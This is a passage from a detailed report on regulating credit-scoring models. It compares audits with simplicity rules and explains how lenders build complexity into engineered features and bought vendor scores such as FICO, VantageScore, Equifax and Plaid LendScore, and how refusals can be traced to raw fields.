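Both audits did better than both simple models on accuracy and on the approval gap. The general audit focused on variables that predict default well, such as the share of accounts ever delinquent. The targeted audit added the average card limit and a measure of recent card repayment behaviour, which are more informative about group differences. The approvals are simulated, and everyone in the sample had already obtained a card, so the figures may not apply to people lenders reject.

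In the second test, the regulator cared only about a downturn. The researchers assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in bad times and all repay in good times, which makes the test more a stylised stress test than a forecast. The error in bad times was 0.156 with the targeted audit, 0.178 with no constraint and 0.196 with the lender's preferred simple model.

Blattner and colleagues conclude that both sides gain from complex models with audits, but in this second test, whether the lender gains depends on which simple model is used for comparison. With a weight of 80% on good times, the lender's average error is about 0.131 under the targeted audit. That is lower than the 0.142 from the regulator's preferred simple model, but higher than the 0.123 from a simple model of the lender's own choosing. A lender might therefore prefer a loosely enforced simplicity rule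 to a targeted audit.

In their comparison of methods, a linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, against 0.0934 for the boosted trees and 0.1103 for the five-variable model. About 85% of the gap between the trees and the five-variable model therefore comes from using only five variables, and about 15% from the linear form.

Another result is close to a real-data example of the one-feature argument. A logistic regression whose only input was a commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, clearly lower than that of the five-variable model. It is the simplest model in the study by number of inputs, but most of the computation happens inside the score.

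### If the lender chooses the features

In this theory the features are given, not chosen by the lender. Under a ban, the regulator controls both which few features go into the model and their coefficients. That is why the ban aligns the two sides so well but also reduces accuracy so much.

If the lender can add z to the list, both effects disappear. The "simple" model becomes an exact copy of the unconstrained one, with an error of 0.0934 and an approval gap of 4.55 points. The rule then constrains nothing, though the model looks transparent. The measured effects of a ban therefore apply only to a ban that also controls features, and a rule about form alone may have almost no effect on the lender.

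This strengthens the case for audits, provided that the regulator runs them on the right variables. An examiner who summarises the one-feature regression by its own input finds only a slope of 1 on z, which reveals nothing. The audit that Blattner and colleagues propose instead relates the final predictions to variables that the regulator picks from the credit file. It works the same way however many features, scores or sub-models lie in between. The regulator needs applicants' data as well as the lender's predictions, and in the main version of the theory the regulator also knows how borrowers' characteristics relate to repayment.

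### What real simplicity costs

A limit that does make a model simpler has drawbacks, some of them for borrowers. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts the best. An applicant's true quality depends on their features, not their group, but a smaller share of the disadvantaged group has the features that go with high quality. A simple rule puts applicants who match on certain features into one cell, ignores their other features, and gives everyone in the cell its average score.

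They prove that for any such rule that lumps together people of different quality, a more complex rule exists that accepts better applicants and more members of the disadvantaged group. They also prove that simplification creates a new reason to look at group membership. In their example, a college stops reading admissions essays, so disadvantaged students who write well can no longer show it. If strong essays are rarer in their group, the college can now predict better by marking down the whole group.

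The proof requires each cell to be defined by the values of given features, so a rule that sorts people by bands of z does not count as simple. A lender that evades a simplicity requirement by moving complexity into its features therefore avoids this harm to disadvantaged applicants, but also prevents whatever benefit the requirement was supposed to bring. The first result is also hard to use in lending, because the better rule may treat two otherwise identical applicants differently according to their group, which US law bars lenders from doing by race or sex.

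Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a fairer and more accurate complex rule exists, but a lender that cares only about accuracy has no reason to look for it. Their result is therefore consistent with the credit card data, in which the lender's simple model had a smaller approval gap than its unconstrained complex one. The audits in the credit card study pushed the lender towards such a rule.

Zhang estimates how much profit a firm loses by using a truly simple model. The data come from a retailer that mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of about 177,000 households in 2003. A neural network that chose whom to mail would have earned $3.03 per customer. The best three-clause rule that Zhang's search found would have earned $2.80, and mailing everyone would have earned $2.42. The rule selects people who bought a lot at Christmas but spent little in spring, or who spent little during the previous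 year's holiday promotion. Using it instead of the neural network would cost the firm 23 cents per customer, or 7.5% of profit, although the difference is not statistically significant for rules with about three or more clauses.

The two methods earned similar amounts from mostly different people. Each would have mailed coupons to about 18% of customers, but only about 6% would have received one under both. Switching to a simple rule in lending could likewise change who gets a loan while barely affecting profits. Targeting coupons is much easier than predicting default, though, and Zhang attributes the small loss of profit to the limited differences in how customers responded.

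Zhang also compares the loss with the penalty for breaking a regulation on explanations. For 10 million customers, the simple rule would cost $2.3 million per campaign. A fine of about $20 million with an assumed 10% chance of enforcement has an expected cost of $2 million, so ignoring the regulation would be slightly cheaper. If the regulation covers only the final model, it would be cheaper still for the firm to technically comply by using its black box's output as a feature in a simple model.

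### The case for simplicity rules

A targeted audit works only if the regulator knows what to look for. A regulator may not know how a lender's interests differ from the public's, or may be unable to examine how the lender trained its model. The best argument for simplicity rules is that a blunt limit on all models requires none of that knowledge. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, favours such limits when simple models are nearly as good as complex ones, the conflict of interest is severe, or the regulator knows little about the training.

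The cost of auditing matters too. In their worked example, a lender chooses between a risky and a conservative lending rule. The regulator's expected benefit is 2 whether it does not regulate or bans the risky rule. Auditing the trained model before use gives a benefit of 2.75 minus the cost of the audit, so it is worthwhile only if the audit costs less than 0.75. If the regulator audits only after risky lending has coincided with a downturn, it pays a quarter of the cost on average, so the audit is worthwhile at any cost below 3. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a ban can be reasonable when audits are expensive and the regulator cannot wait for bad outcomes.

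All of this assumes that the ban works. When the conflict of interest is severe, the lender has the most to gain by moving its preferred model into a feature, so a rule that restricts only the model's form is weakest where a ban would be most useful. A regulator who can't examine the training will also have trouble telling an ordinary feature from the output of another model.

The argument is stronger for a rule that fixes the features as well as the form. In the credit card data, a linear model on all 518 variables had only about 3% more error than the boosted trees, so limiting lenders to a long list of permitted features need not reduce accuracy much. However, nobody could keep track of 518 terms at once, and many of these variables are themselves calculations, such as one called "bankcard balance magnitude algorithm". The regulator would have to publish a definition for every feature,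 but an examiner could then recompute each one from an applicant's file without knowing how the lender trained any model.

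## Complexity built into the lender's own features

Lenders routinely compute features from raw data before fitting a regression. Their methods range from sorting one field into bands to running a neural network over the whole file. Towards the neural network end of that range, most of the prediction happens inside the features, and a reader learns very little from the final equation. The extreme case is a regression whose only input is a black box's output.

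### Bands and ratios

The mildest method is the weight-of-evidence coding behind the homeowner's scorecard, which gives band *i* of a raw field the value

WoEᵢ = ln(share of all non-defaulters in band *i* / share of all defaulters in band *i*)

This lets a straight-line model fit a curve. Suppose people who use none of their card limits default often, people who use a little rarely default, and heavy users default often. A regression on the raw percentage of the limit used can only slope one way. After the coding, the first and last bands both have negative values, so a single coefficient fits the whole pattern.

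The coded value also equals the log-odds of repayment in the band minus the log-odds in the whole sample. Each coded input is therefore a one-field credit model fitted to past loans. The feature z that copied a black box was also a log-odds, but it was calculated from everything in the applicant's file.

A validator who reviews a coded field sees a short table of bands and default rates and can recompute every value from the loan data, but the analyst's choices still matter. *Modular Architectures for Interpretable Credit Scoring for Heterogeneous Borrower Data* (2025), which builds models from American Express card data, describes a fairly strict procedure. An algorithm picks the bands so that risk only rises or only falls across them, which would rule out the curve above. Missing values get their own band, so an applicant can gain or lose points because a record is absent. The researchers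 then drop any feature that ranks borrowers too weakly, fails a significance test or has an unstable distribution.

A ratio combines two raw fields into one number. Someone who owes $2,000 on a $4,000 limit and someone who owes $20,000 on a $40,000 limit both use 50% of their limits, so a model that has only the ratio treats them alike. With the ratio, the effect of owing another $1,000 depends on the limit, which a regression on the two raw fields could not represent, but the validator sees only a familiar variable calculated by division.

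Even a simple ratio can contain a model. A mortgage lender's loan-to-value ratio divides the loan by the value of the home, which the lender may estimate by machine learning. A validator who checked only the division would miss that model. Only a few respondents told the EBA that banks did this, but supervisors in several countries thought the practice might be more common than reported and knew of projects that banks were already putting in place.

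### Rules taken from decision trees

A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions about their data. An analyst can turn each path through the tree into a feature that equals 1 for applicants who follow the path and 0 for everyone else. Folpmers and Torn (2021), in *Credit-Risk Models Based on Machine Learning*, give the example of a borrower who lives in a rural area and whose loan is between 60% and 80% of the property's value. This converts several raw fields into a set of yes-or-no features, and the validator sees each one as a rule in words with one coefficient.

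According to *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), a tree with L end points can produce rules that join up to L − 1 conditions. A tree with two end points gives only one-condition rules, and a tree with five gives eight rules, the longest with up to four conditions. A lender that keeps its trees small therefore limits how many raw fields each feature can use.

Penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR), which Dumitrescu and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes a fixed procedure out of this idea. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, describe it in two steps:

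1. For each field, the method fits a tree with a single split and creates a feature that equals 1 when the field is above the threshold. For each pair of fields, it fits a tree with two splits. The resulting feature equals 1 when the more informative field is below its threshold and the other is above its own.
2. The original fields and all the new features go into a logistic regression that minimises −L(θ) + λP(θ). Here L(θ) is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the coefficients θ fit past loans. P(θ) is a penalty on the coefficients, and λ sets its strength.

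The adaptive lasso, a common penalty, sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. With 50 raw fields and one rule per pair, the first step creates 50 single-split features and 1,225 pair features, so the regression starts from 1,325 candidates, including the original fields. The validator sees the remaining features, which might include "young accounts and high balances", a kind of combination that a plain additive model cannot represent. The final list does not show how many other combinations the method tested.

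When Schwartz and colleagues tested PLTR on loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, it predicted less accurately than both XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method, and an explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM adds up one curve for each input and stores the curves, so a validator can plot them. It can capture the same nonlinear effects as a banded field, but it keeps them in the final model, where reviewers can see them.

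Complex features could add little to the prediction of default on these loans. A plain logistic regression with all 87 inputs scored 0.665, XGBoost 0.669 and the EBM 0.674, on a scale where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Adding up to nine interactions between pairs of inputs to the EBM improved no performance measure by more than 0.4%. One interaction in the full model implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune the models extensively, so a better-tuned XGBoost model might have had a larger lead over the logistic regression.

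They also used XGBoost just to choose inputs, so it does not appear in the finished equation. They trained it on all the inputs, ranked the inputs by their Shapley values, and kept the top ten for the readable model, which then performed about as well as XGBoost. The French banks' federation told the EBA that its members used machine learning mainly to select features and to rank borrowers by risk. Choosing inputs with a black box moves much less complexity into the features than computing them with one. Once the lender has chosen the inputs, no applicant's data pass through XGBoost, and a validator can test the choice by trying other inputs.

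### Leaves and hidden layers

A lender can also feed the internal results of a complex model into a simple one. A boosted-tree model sends each applicant to one end point, or leaf, in every tree and adds up the values attached to those leaves. For a model that predicts default, and leaving aside a constant, the sum is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = Σₖ Σₗ wₖₗ × [applicant is in leaf *l* of tree *k*]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. This is the equation of a logistic regression whose inputs are the leaves. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, the regression has 800 yes-or-no inputs, and 100 of them equal 1 for any applicant. A lender could describe its boosted-tree model as "logistic regression with machine-learned features" without changing any of its predictions.

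The same is true of most neural networks that predict a yes-or-no outcome, because their last layer is a logistic regression on the outputs of the layer before. If the lender calls those outputs features, the final model becomes a short weighted sum. The validator then gets columns of numbers with no names or obvious meaning, rather than the hundreds of rules in a leaf-based model, each of which a person could read.

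Validators seem to find such designs difficult. *Modular Architectures* notes that regulatory validation is more complicated when a neural network extracts the features for a logistic regression. The French banks told the EBA that a scoring model with features drawn from a "pseudo social network" had been hard to implement and to validate.

Simple models can also combine into a layered one. In one of its designs, *Modular Architectures* trains separate logistic regressions on late payments, spending, payments, balances and risk indicators, then combines their predictions in another logistic regression. The researchers call the result interpretable, and their combined models ranked borrowers very well, with a Gini coefficient above 0.90 on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). A logistic regression on the predicted probabilities of other logistic regressions has the structure of a small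 neural network. This one is easier to follow than most networks because each part has a clear subject. But a reviewer who saw only the last equation would see five inputs with plain names and none of the many fields behind them, some of which have anonymous codes such as "D_63".

### What practitioners report

The most direct account of this practice is *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (2018), in which Unceta, Nin and Pujol describe modelling at BBVA, the Spanish bank where two of them worked. They explain that logistic regression misses non-linear patterns and that these "are usually modelled during pre-processing", when experts craft a set of highly predictive new variables. They call the resulting pipelines non-decomposable, in Lipton's sense that the parts no longer have an intuitive meaning. They add that a risk analyst finds the variables by tedious trial and error,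 which is expensive and delays the model's launch.

They illustrated the point with 1,328 mortgages that BBVA had granted in Mexico in 2015 to people who were not yet customers. Each loan had 19 raw attributes. To imitate a standard pipeline, they created four new variables and put them into a logistic regression with the borrower's age and economic level.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy on test loans |
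|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw attributes | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Four engineered variables, age and economic level | 0.77 |
| Boosted trees | All 19 raw attributes | 0.79 |
| Decision tree that copies the engineered pipeline | Raw attributes | 0.71 |
| Decision tree that copies the boosted trees | Raw attributes | 0.74 |

On these figures, feature engineering closed five percentage points of the seven-point gap between the plain regression and the boosted trees. But the figures are weak evidence for the size of the effect. Since 1,025 of the 1,328 borrowers repaid, predicting repayment for everyone would also have been about 77% accurate. The test set had only about 266 loans, so five points is roughly 13 loans. The study is more useful for what it reports about normal practice than for its measurements.

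The researchers proposed that the bank replace the pipeline with a copy. To make one, they generated a million artificial applicants, recorded how the pipeline classified each, and trained a decision tree to predict those classifications from the raw attributes. Because the tree would make the decisions, its explanations would describe the model in use, which avoids Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations. But averaged over 100 runs, the copy of the engineered pipeline was six points less accurate than the pipeline itself and no better than a logistic regression on the raw data. The researchers also set no limit on the size of the trees, so a copy could be too large to read.

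Three years later, Folpmers and Torn, of the consultancy Deloitte in the Netherlands, reported that hybrids of machine-made features and logistic regression were growing in popularity. They wrote that tree-based rules can easily multiply the number of candidate features by 30, for example from 50 to 1,500. An algorithm then adds features to the regression one at a time, often with a penalty for each addition to keep the model short. The finished model may need only a few "super parameters", each combining several conditions.

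Folpmers and Torn asked whether it is fair to count such a feature as one parameter. The rule about rural borrowers has a single coefficient, but the tree also chose two fields and two cut-offs to create it. A penalty that counts only the coefficient understates how complex the fitting was. They also doubted that these features would stay reliable, because a search through 1,500 candidates can be unstable and a rule fitted to data from before 2020 does not reflect the pandemic. They noted that in at least some applications, the hybrid predicts about as well as an ordinary logistic regression, and its only advantage is that it uses fewer inputs. In those cases the lender gets a shorter final model but has to validate more complicated features.

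Software companies now sell this kind of search. In its marketing article *Why 'Glass Box' Models Win*, dotData offers to explore "millions of hypotheses" in a lender's tables of transactions and payments. The lender can then put the resulting features into transparent models such as EBMs. One such feature is five or more payments that failed for lack of funds in the last 90 days. The article is evidence that the product is on sale, but not reliable evidence of how many lenders buy it or how well it works.

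The company says it can supply each feature's logic as SQL, the standard language for database queries, so that a risk team can check how the lender computes it. That makes individual features easier to audit than a network's outputs, but it doesn't show whether the search selected a feature by chance. If software tested a million features unrelated to default and kept those that passed a significance test at the 5% level, about 50,000 would pass by chance. A validator needs to know how many features the software tried and to test the ones it kept on loans not used in the search.

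It is unclear how common these designs are. The accounts from BBVA and Deloitte are credible, but they come from a handful of people and are several years old. Other evidence suggests that banks made less use of machine learning in their capital models. The trade body AFME told the EBA that many of its members did not use machine learning directly in capital calculations, and another respondent said that banks still rarely used complex machine learning to assess credit risk. Adoption has probably grown since. Schwartz and colleagues cite an EBA figure that about 54% of European banks were using AI to score credit or assess creditworthiness by November 2024, but this figure does not separate banks that use AI to make features from those that use it as the final model.

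### What makes a feature understandable

Engineered features can also make a model easier to understand. A loan officer can learn more at a glance from "percent of accounts never delinquent" than from a list of several hundred monthly payments. The number of calculations behind a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether people can use it.

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) divides feature interpretability into separate properties, drawing on projects in child welfare, education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring. Five are especially relevant to credit. The definitions below come from the paper, and the credit examples apply them to the kinds of features that lenders and researchers use.

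| Property | What it requires | A credit feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that the user knows | "D_63" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that the user can reason about | The logarithm of income |
| Meaningful | A reason to believe that the feature relates to the outcome | Living in New York, for an applicant who sees no link to repayment |
| Trackable | A clear link to the raw data behind the value | An income that the lender filled in with the average and did not flag |
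| Simulatable | Enough information to recompute the value | "Spending trend", with no formula |

An applicant mostly needs features that are understandable and meaningful, while a validator also needs to be able to recompute them. A feature can be understandable without being meaningful. In the child welfare project, social workers used a linear model with more than 400 handmade features to predict risk to children. One reviewer understood the feature "2 parents have missing date-of-birth" but could not imagine why it should lower the risk.

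Most of the confusion and distrust in that project came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation, even though the features were hand-picked and written in ordinary language. Zytek and colleagues conclude that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They base this on their experience in fields other than lending, so it is not a measured result for credit. Researchers have also done little to test the idea. Of 106 papers that Zytek and colleagues reviewed for mentions of interpretable features, 30 offered a definition or measure, and only one directly measured interpretability with users.

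Some transformations are easy to reverse. If the model uses the square root of income, the lender can square it to show the original figure. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents software that converts explanations between the features a model needs and the features people can read. A feature that combines several fields is harder to reverse, because applicants with different data can have the same value. To explain it, the lender has to use the raw data to work out how much each field contributed.

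### Tracing a refusal back to three fields

Suppose that another lender scores our homeowner with a feature it calls "repayment strain", which it builds from three raw fields:

strain = (monthly loan payments + 5% of card balances) / monthly income

| | Homeowner | Average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly loan payments | $1,200 | $900 |
| Card balances | $16,000 | $6,000 |
| Monthly income | $4,000 | $5,000 |
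| Repayment strain | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The lender's scorecard subtracts one point for every 0.01 of strain. The homeowner therefore loses 26 points compared with the average applicant, more than on any other characteristic, and the lender refuses the application.

If the notice gives "repayment strain" as the main reason, the homeowner learns almost nothing, and the label may not be specific enough for Regulation B. "Loan payments and card balances too high for your income" would be much better, but the homeowner still would not know which of the three fields counted most against them.

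The lender can find out by starting from the average applicant and changing one field at a time to the homeowner's value. The order matters, because raising the card balances first adds 0.10 to the strain (the extra $500 divided by an income of $5,000), while raising them after lowering the income adds 0.125. Averaging each field's effect over every possible order gives its Shapley value. By this measure, card balances account for 11.25 of the 26 lost points, income for 8 and loan payments for 6.75, so card balances would be the most informative reason to give.

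The same method works when the feature is one of many inputs to a larger model. The lender first calculates how many points the feature cost the applicant, then divides them among the raw fields:

field's share of the points = feature's points × (field's effect on the feature / total change in the feature)

For the card balances, this is 26 × 0.1125 / 0.26, or 11.25 again. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) applies this rule repeatedly, from the last model back to the first. Each model in the chain can be a linear equation, a set of trees or a neural network.

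One study tested a way to trace a credit model's explanation back through the scores that feed it. It used the home-equity records that FICO released, without the external risk estimate, and split the other fields into three groups. A boosted-tree model produced a fraud score from the first group, and a neural network produced a credit score from the second. A second boosted-tree model then combined both scores with the third group. Explaining only that last model ranked the fraud and credit scores as extremely important, which would tell an applicant little. Tracing the two scores back to their inputs showed that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment, either of which a lender could give as a reason on a refusal notice.

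The result still depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose the lender compares our homeowner with people who only just passed, who typically have loan payments of $1,150, card balances of $12,000 and an income of $5,000. Their strain is 0.35, so the homeowner is 15 points worse. Income now accounts for 9.4 of those points, card balances for 4.5 and loan payments for 1.1. The main reason has changed from card balances to income, although the homeowner, the feature and the scorecard are the same. The CFPB's commentary accepts both comparison groups for choosing among scored factors, but does not discuss splitting one factor into its raw fields.

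Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend comparing the applicant with a group of many real people and averaging the results, because comparing with a single average person can be misleading when the model is not linear. They also suggest choosing the group according to the question. These steps make the calculation sounder, but someone at the lender still has to pick the group.

Applicants also can't work out from the shares how much they would gain by changing something. If the homeowner cut the card balances to the average of $6,000, the score would rise by 12.5 points, not 11.25. Paying them off would add 20 points. Applicants need these numbers to decide what to do next, and the lender can calculate them only by rerunning the whole pipeline with different raw data.

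In longer chains, the method also loses some of the guarantees of exact Shapley values. Two pipelines that give every applicant the same score can produce different reasons if they divide the calculation into different steps. A lender that moved part of its model into a feature could therefore change the reasons on its notices without changing any decision. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest that it may be better, for high-stakes decisions, to compute exact values for the whole pipeline or use an interpretable model. A lender that built all the features itself has the access to do either.

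## Scores and data bought from credit bureaus and other vendors

A lender that computes its own features can trace a refusal back to the raw data. It usually can't do this with a vendor score, because the vendor runs the model and delivers only a number and a few reason codes. That number has one line and one coefficient on the lender's scorecard, even if the vendor calculated it from hundreds of variables.

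### One line on the card

The scorecard below, with invented figures, is one that a small lender might use. "Good" borrowers repay and "bad" ones default.

| Line on the card | Band | Points | Share of good borrowers | Share of bad borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor score | under 620 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| | 620 to 699 | 25 | 30% | 35% |
| | 700 or more | 50 | 60% | 15% |
| Debt payments, as % of income | above 40 | 0 | 30% | 50% |
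| | up to 40 | 15 | 70% | 50% |
| Time in current job | under 2 years | 0 | 35% | 50% |
| | 2 years or more | 10 | 65% | 50% |

Good borrowers average 37.5 points on the vendor line and bad borrowers 16.25, a gap of 21.25 points. The gap is 3 points for debt payments and 1.5 for time in the job. The total score is the sum of the three lines, so good borrowers score 25.75 points more on average, and the vendor score accounts for 83% of that difference. A validator who understands only the lender's own two lines can explain just the other 17%.

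If the vendor score were removed, a refitted regression would give the card's other lines more weight, so the card would lose less than 83% of its predictive power. But bought scores can be very strong predictors, as Blattner and colleagues' regression on a single commercial score showed.

The amount of modelling behind a vendor score varies by product. FICO Score 9 has 13 scorecards, each for a different group of people, according to FICO's September 2018 white paper *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers*. A typical card has 12 to 20 variables, so the 13 cards together have roughly 160 to 260, counting any repeats, although each applicant is scored on only one card.

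VantageScore 4.0, a rival score that the three national US credit bureaus sell, has seven scorecards. VantageScore (2017) published a diagram of how it assigns people to them. A first score sorts people with full credit files into higher and lower risk groups, and a second score divides each group again. The scorecard for each resulting segment then produces the score that the lender buys. One line on a lender's own scorecard can therefore depend on three models run in sequence.

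An applicant's score also depends on which bureau the lender uses. VantageScore ran the same algorithm on a million people's files at all three bureaus, and 92.2% of them got three scores within a 40-point range. The other 8% or so had larger differences, because the bureaus hold different records. On the small lender's card, someone with a score of 610 at one bureau and 655 at another would get either 0 or 25 points, depending on the bureau.

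### Machine learning that ends up in a scorecard

FICO describes several ways to use machine learning while keeping a scorecard as the final model. One is to search for new inputs. FICO's *How to Build Credit Risk Models Using AI and Machine Learning* gives the example of card utilisation and missed payments, two standard inputs that may predict better in a nonlinear combination. FICO can put that combination into a traditional scorecard "to ensure explainability in ways that regulators are accustomed to".

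This is unusually direct evidence that regulators' habits affect where a seller puts complexity. However, FICO is describing models it builds for clients, and the article does not show that the standard FICO Score contains features made this way.

Another method trains a scorecard to imitate a more complex model. FICO's *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* describes a home-equity portfolio in which 0.2% of loans had defaulted. Many bands had too few defaults for the usual weight-of-evidence calculation, so FICO trained a "teacher", a large collection of small decision trees. It then used the teacher's scores in each band to estimate the weight of evidence for a "student", a set of segmented scorecards. FICO reports that the student predicted almost as well as the teacher.

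Once finished, the student model doesn't need the teacher, unlike the regression that copied a black box through a single feature. A reader can follow every step from the applicant's data to the score. The complexity is in the development process. A validator who wanted to know why a band was worth 12 points would have to examine the teacher, because the loan outcomes alone would not reproduce the number.

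FICO recommends this approach for businesses that hesitate to use machine learning directly. It also says it can now make machine learning models explainable enough to withstand regulatory scrutiny, which would mean a scorecard is no longer the only option.

FICO's white paper suggests that scorecards are only slightly less accurate than more complex models. FICO researchers trained boosted trees and a neural network on the same data and predictors as FICO Score 9. They compared the models by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap at any score between the cumulative shares of defaulters and non-defaulters. A KS of 100 means perfect separation. On credit card accounts, the scorecards reached 63.2, the neural network 63.5 and the boosted trees 64.3.

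FICO sells scorecards, so it has an interest in that result. Every model in the test also used credit bureau characteristics that FICO had developed over 25 years, and the test doesn't show how much of the pattern-finding FICO had already done in developing them. In a footnote, FICO acknowledges that without the latest machine learning, capturing nuanced patterns takes "considerable manual effort", including complex characteristics and segmentation. The scorecards took about 800 hours of work to build, compared with 40 for the boosted trees.

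One reason the white paper gives for the design is that it can be explained to regulators, lenders and consumers. The paper also reports a problem that a seller would want to avoid under any rules. In a simulation of people paying down their card debt, the boosted trees lowered the score for 9.2% of them, while the FICO Score did not fall for anyone.

VantageScore used machine learning for a narrower group, people whose credit files had not changed in six months. According to VantageScore (2022), its algorithms search "tens of thousands of multidimensional combinations" of credit-file data.

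The analysts then turned the best combinations into fixed attributes, which VantageScore's chief executive said "can be reason coded" and fit into a fully compliant model. They therefore designed the attributes partly to meet the rules on explanations.

Each machine-made attribute got its own reason code under the FCRA. As with "repayment strain", an applicant can't tell from the code which of the combined behaviours counted. The new model ranked the people it had newly made scorable slightly better than its predecessor did, with a Gini coefficient of 52.1 against 49.7 (100 is perfect).

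### Equifax's constrained neural network

Equifax, one of the three bureaus, openly uses a more complex final model for some of its scores. In *Q&A*, Conlan (2020) interviewed Chris Yasko, who ran the company's data science lab, about NeuroDecision, a neural network that Equifax constrains to be monotone. It returns a three-digit score, four reason codes and a fifth code for recent enquiries.

Yasko illustrates the constraint with the total balance on an applicant's cards. Default rates generally rise with this balance, but with fluctuations. An unconstrained network would learn the fluctuations, so some people's scores would fall when they paid down their cards. Equifax wants applicants who act on a reason code to get a better score, and it presents the design as a way to meet the FCRA and Regulation B.

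Equifax also interprets those rules more strictly than their wording requires. Yasko argues that a lender may not take its reasons from a second, simpler model that approximates the first, and may use Shapley values only if the model is constrained. The CFPB's commentary requires accurate reasons but does not rule out either method by name. Equifax sells a product that meets this stricter standard, so its interpretation is better evidence of how it designs and markets scores than of what the law requires.

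A neural network and a set of scorecards look the same to a lender that buys the score, because both produce a number with reason codes. A FICO-style scorecard can therefore be a black box to the lender even if the people who built it can read it.

### Thousands of ready-made attributes

Lenders that build their own models can also buy inputs, such as bureau attributes, which are engineered features that a bureau calculates from credit files. Many newer attributes are "trended", meaning they measure change over time.

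Experian's trended attributes summarise 24 months of five fields, including the balance, the payment due and the payment made (Krepper, 2018, *New Trended Attributes to Help Lenders Better Serve Consumers*). That makes 120 values for each account. An Experian slide (2017) shows 1,200 data points for one consumer, which would correspond to ten accounts.

Sellers can create many attributes by applying the same calculation to different types of loans and different periods. VantageScore organises its attributes by industry, behaviour and timeframe. One example is the percentage change in home-equity balances over 12 months. Twenty industries, ten behaviours and four timeframes would produce 800 attributes.

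Credit bureaus sell large catalogues of attributes. Equifax's *Get the Most Comprehensive Attributes to Build Superior Risk Models* advertises more than 7,000, including alternative data from outside the traditional credit file. Experian's *Premier Attributes* (2021) lists over 2,100, and Experian's *Trended 3D* adds more than 2,000. In the UK, TransUnion advertises over 2,000, based on up to 72 months of account history.

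Some vendor attributes are hard to understand from their names. TransUnion's Canadian business sells one called "Aggregate Excess Payment Magnitude", which helps identify people who were increasing their extra payments before they opened a new card. A validator would need the formula to recompute it. Lenders can buy a licence from Experian to see the logic behind its attributes.

The bureaus promote these attributes mainly as a way to improve predictions. Krepper reports that Experian's trended attributes improve custom models by up to 7%. Experian separately sells an add-on that matches each Premier attribute to a standard description for use in refusal notices, so a lender can buy both the inputs to its model and the reasons it gives applicants.

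### Scores from bank transactions

Since late 2025, several companies have launched scores that use cash-flow data, the record of money moving in and out of an applicant's bank accounts. Plaid, which connects financial apps to bank accounts, released one called LendScore. Manning (2025), in *How we built LendScore*, describes how it works:

1. AI models read the text of each transaction and sort it into a category, such as income or discretionary spending.
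2. Plaid adds up the categories over periods such as 30, 60 and 90 days. It built hundreds of features from these totals and from other data, and kept 145.
3. Boosted trees, with monotone constraints, turn the 145 features into a score.
4. Shapley values identify the five features that lowered the score most, and Plaid matches each to a standard reason.

Manning says LendScore supplies reason codes because the FCRA and ECOA require lenders to explain refusals. Plaid also stopped at 145 features, partly to reduce concerns about explainability. Here the rules seem to have affected the model's form and limited its complexity.

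The reasons given to applicants describe only the last step. If the first step mistook a freelancer's fees for transfers between their own accounts, the freelancer might receive the reason "low inflow frequency relative to expenses". That would accurately describe the feature but not the freelancer's finances, and they wouldn't know from it to check how the deposits were labelled.

About 19% of the score's predictive power comes from records of which financial apps people have connected to their accounts. Recent connections to lenders count as a sign of risk.

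Plaid now also sells a more complex version, LendScore Arc, which uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and learns directly from the order and timing of transactions. Plaid recommends it to lenders "comfortable with greater model complexity" and still provides standard reason codes. A lender can use Arc's output in a three-line scorecard, and the scorecard will look just as simple.

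Other sellers have followed similar plans. On 10 November 2025, Experian (2025) announced a score that combines credit, cash-flow and alternative data. FICO and Plaid announced a cash-flow version of FICO's score the following week, according to *FICO upgrades its cash-flow-powered score with real-time data* in National Mortgage News. An analyst told the publication that Experian's score might improve predictions more than FICO's but would add more complexity. FICO emphasised that its score predicts better and is easy to adopt, including that it aligns with FICO's main score. In October 2026, Equifax (2026) expanded access to bank data alongside its credit files through a partnership with Mastercard.

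### How much the extra data adds

The sellers' own figures suggest that bank data helps, but the reported gains vary widely. Manning reports that the first LendScore improved the KS statistic by 9.1% over a benchmark, with gains from 5.2% for car loans to 16.6% for charge cards. Bacudo (2026), in *Plaid launches AI credit & fraud models for lenders*, reports Plaid's claim that the October 2026 version has 42% stronger predictive performance than credit data alone. In early tests, Arc improved on Plaid's core model by 20% for the riskiest borrowers and 24% for the safest.

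Those percentages can't be added or compared directly, because they use different baselines and the later claims don't specify a measure. Yasko advised lenders to be sceptical of anyone who promises a 20% improvement from machine learning on ordinary credit data. His warning doesn't apply directly to Plaid, which adds new data, but it suggests any large gain would have to come more from the data than the algorithm.

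Sellers also promote alternative data as a way to score people with little credit history. According to FinRegLab, more than 50 million US adults lack enough history for the most widely used scores. FICO (2025) says alternative data lets it score over 27 million of 53 million such people. TransUnion's *TruVision Credit Risk* claims up to 60 million with blended data, more than FICO's entire group, so the two companies must be counting differently.

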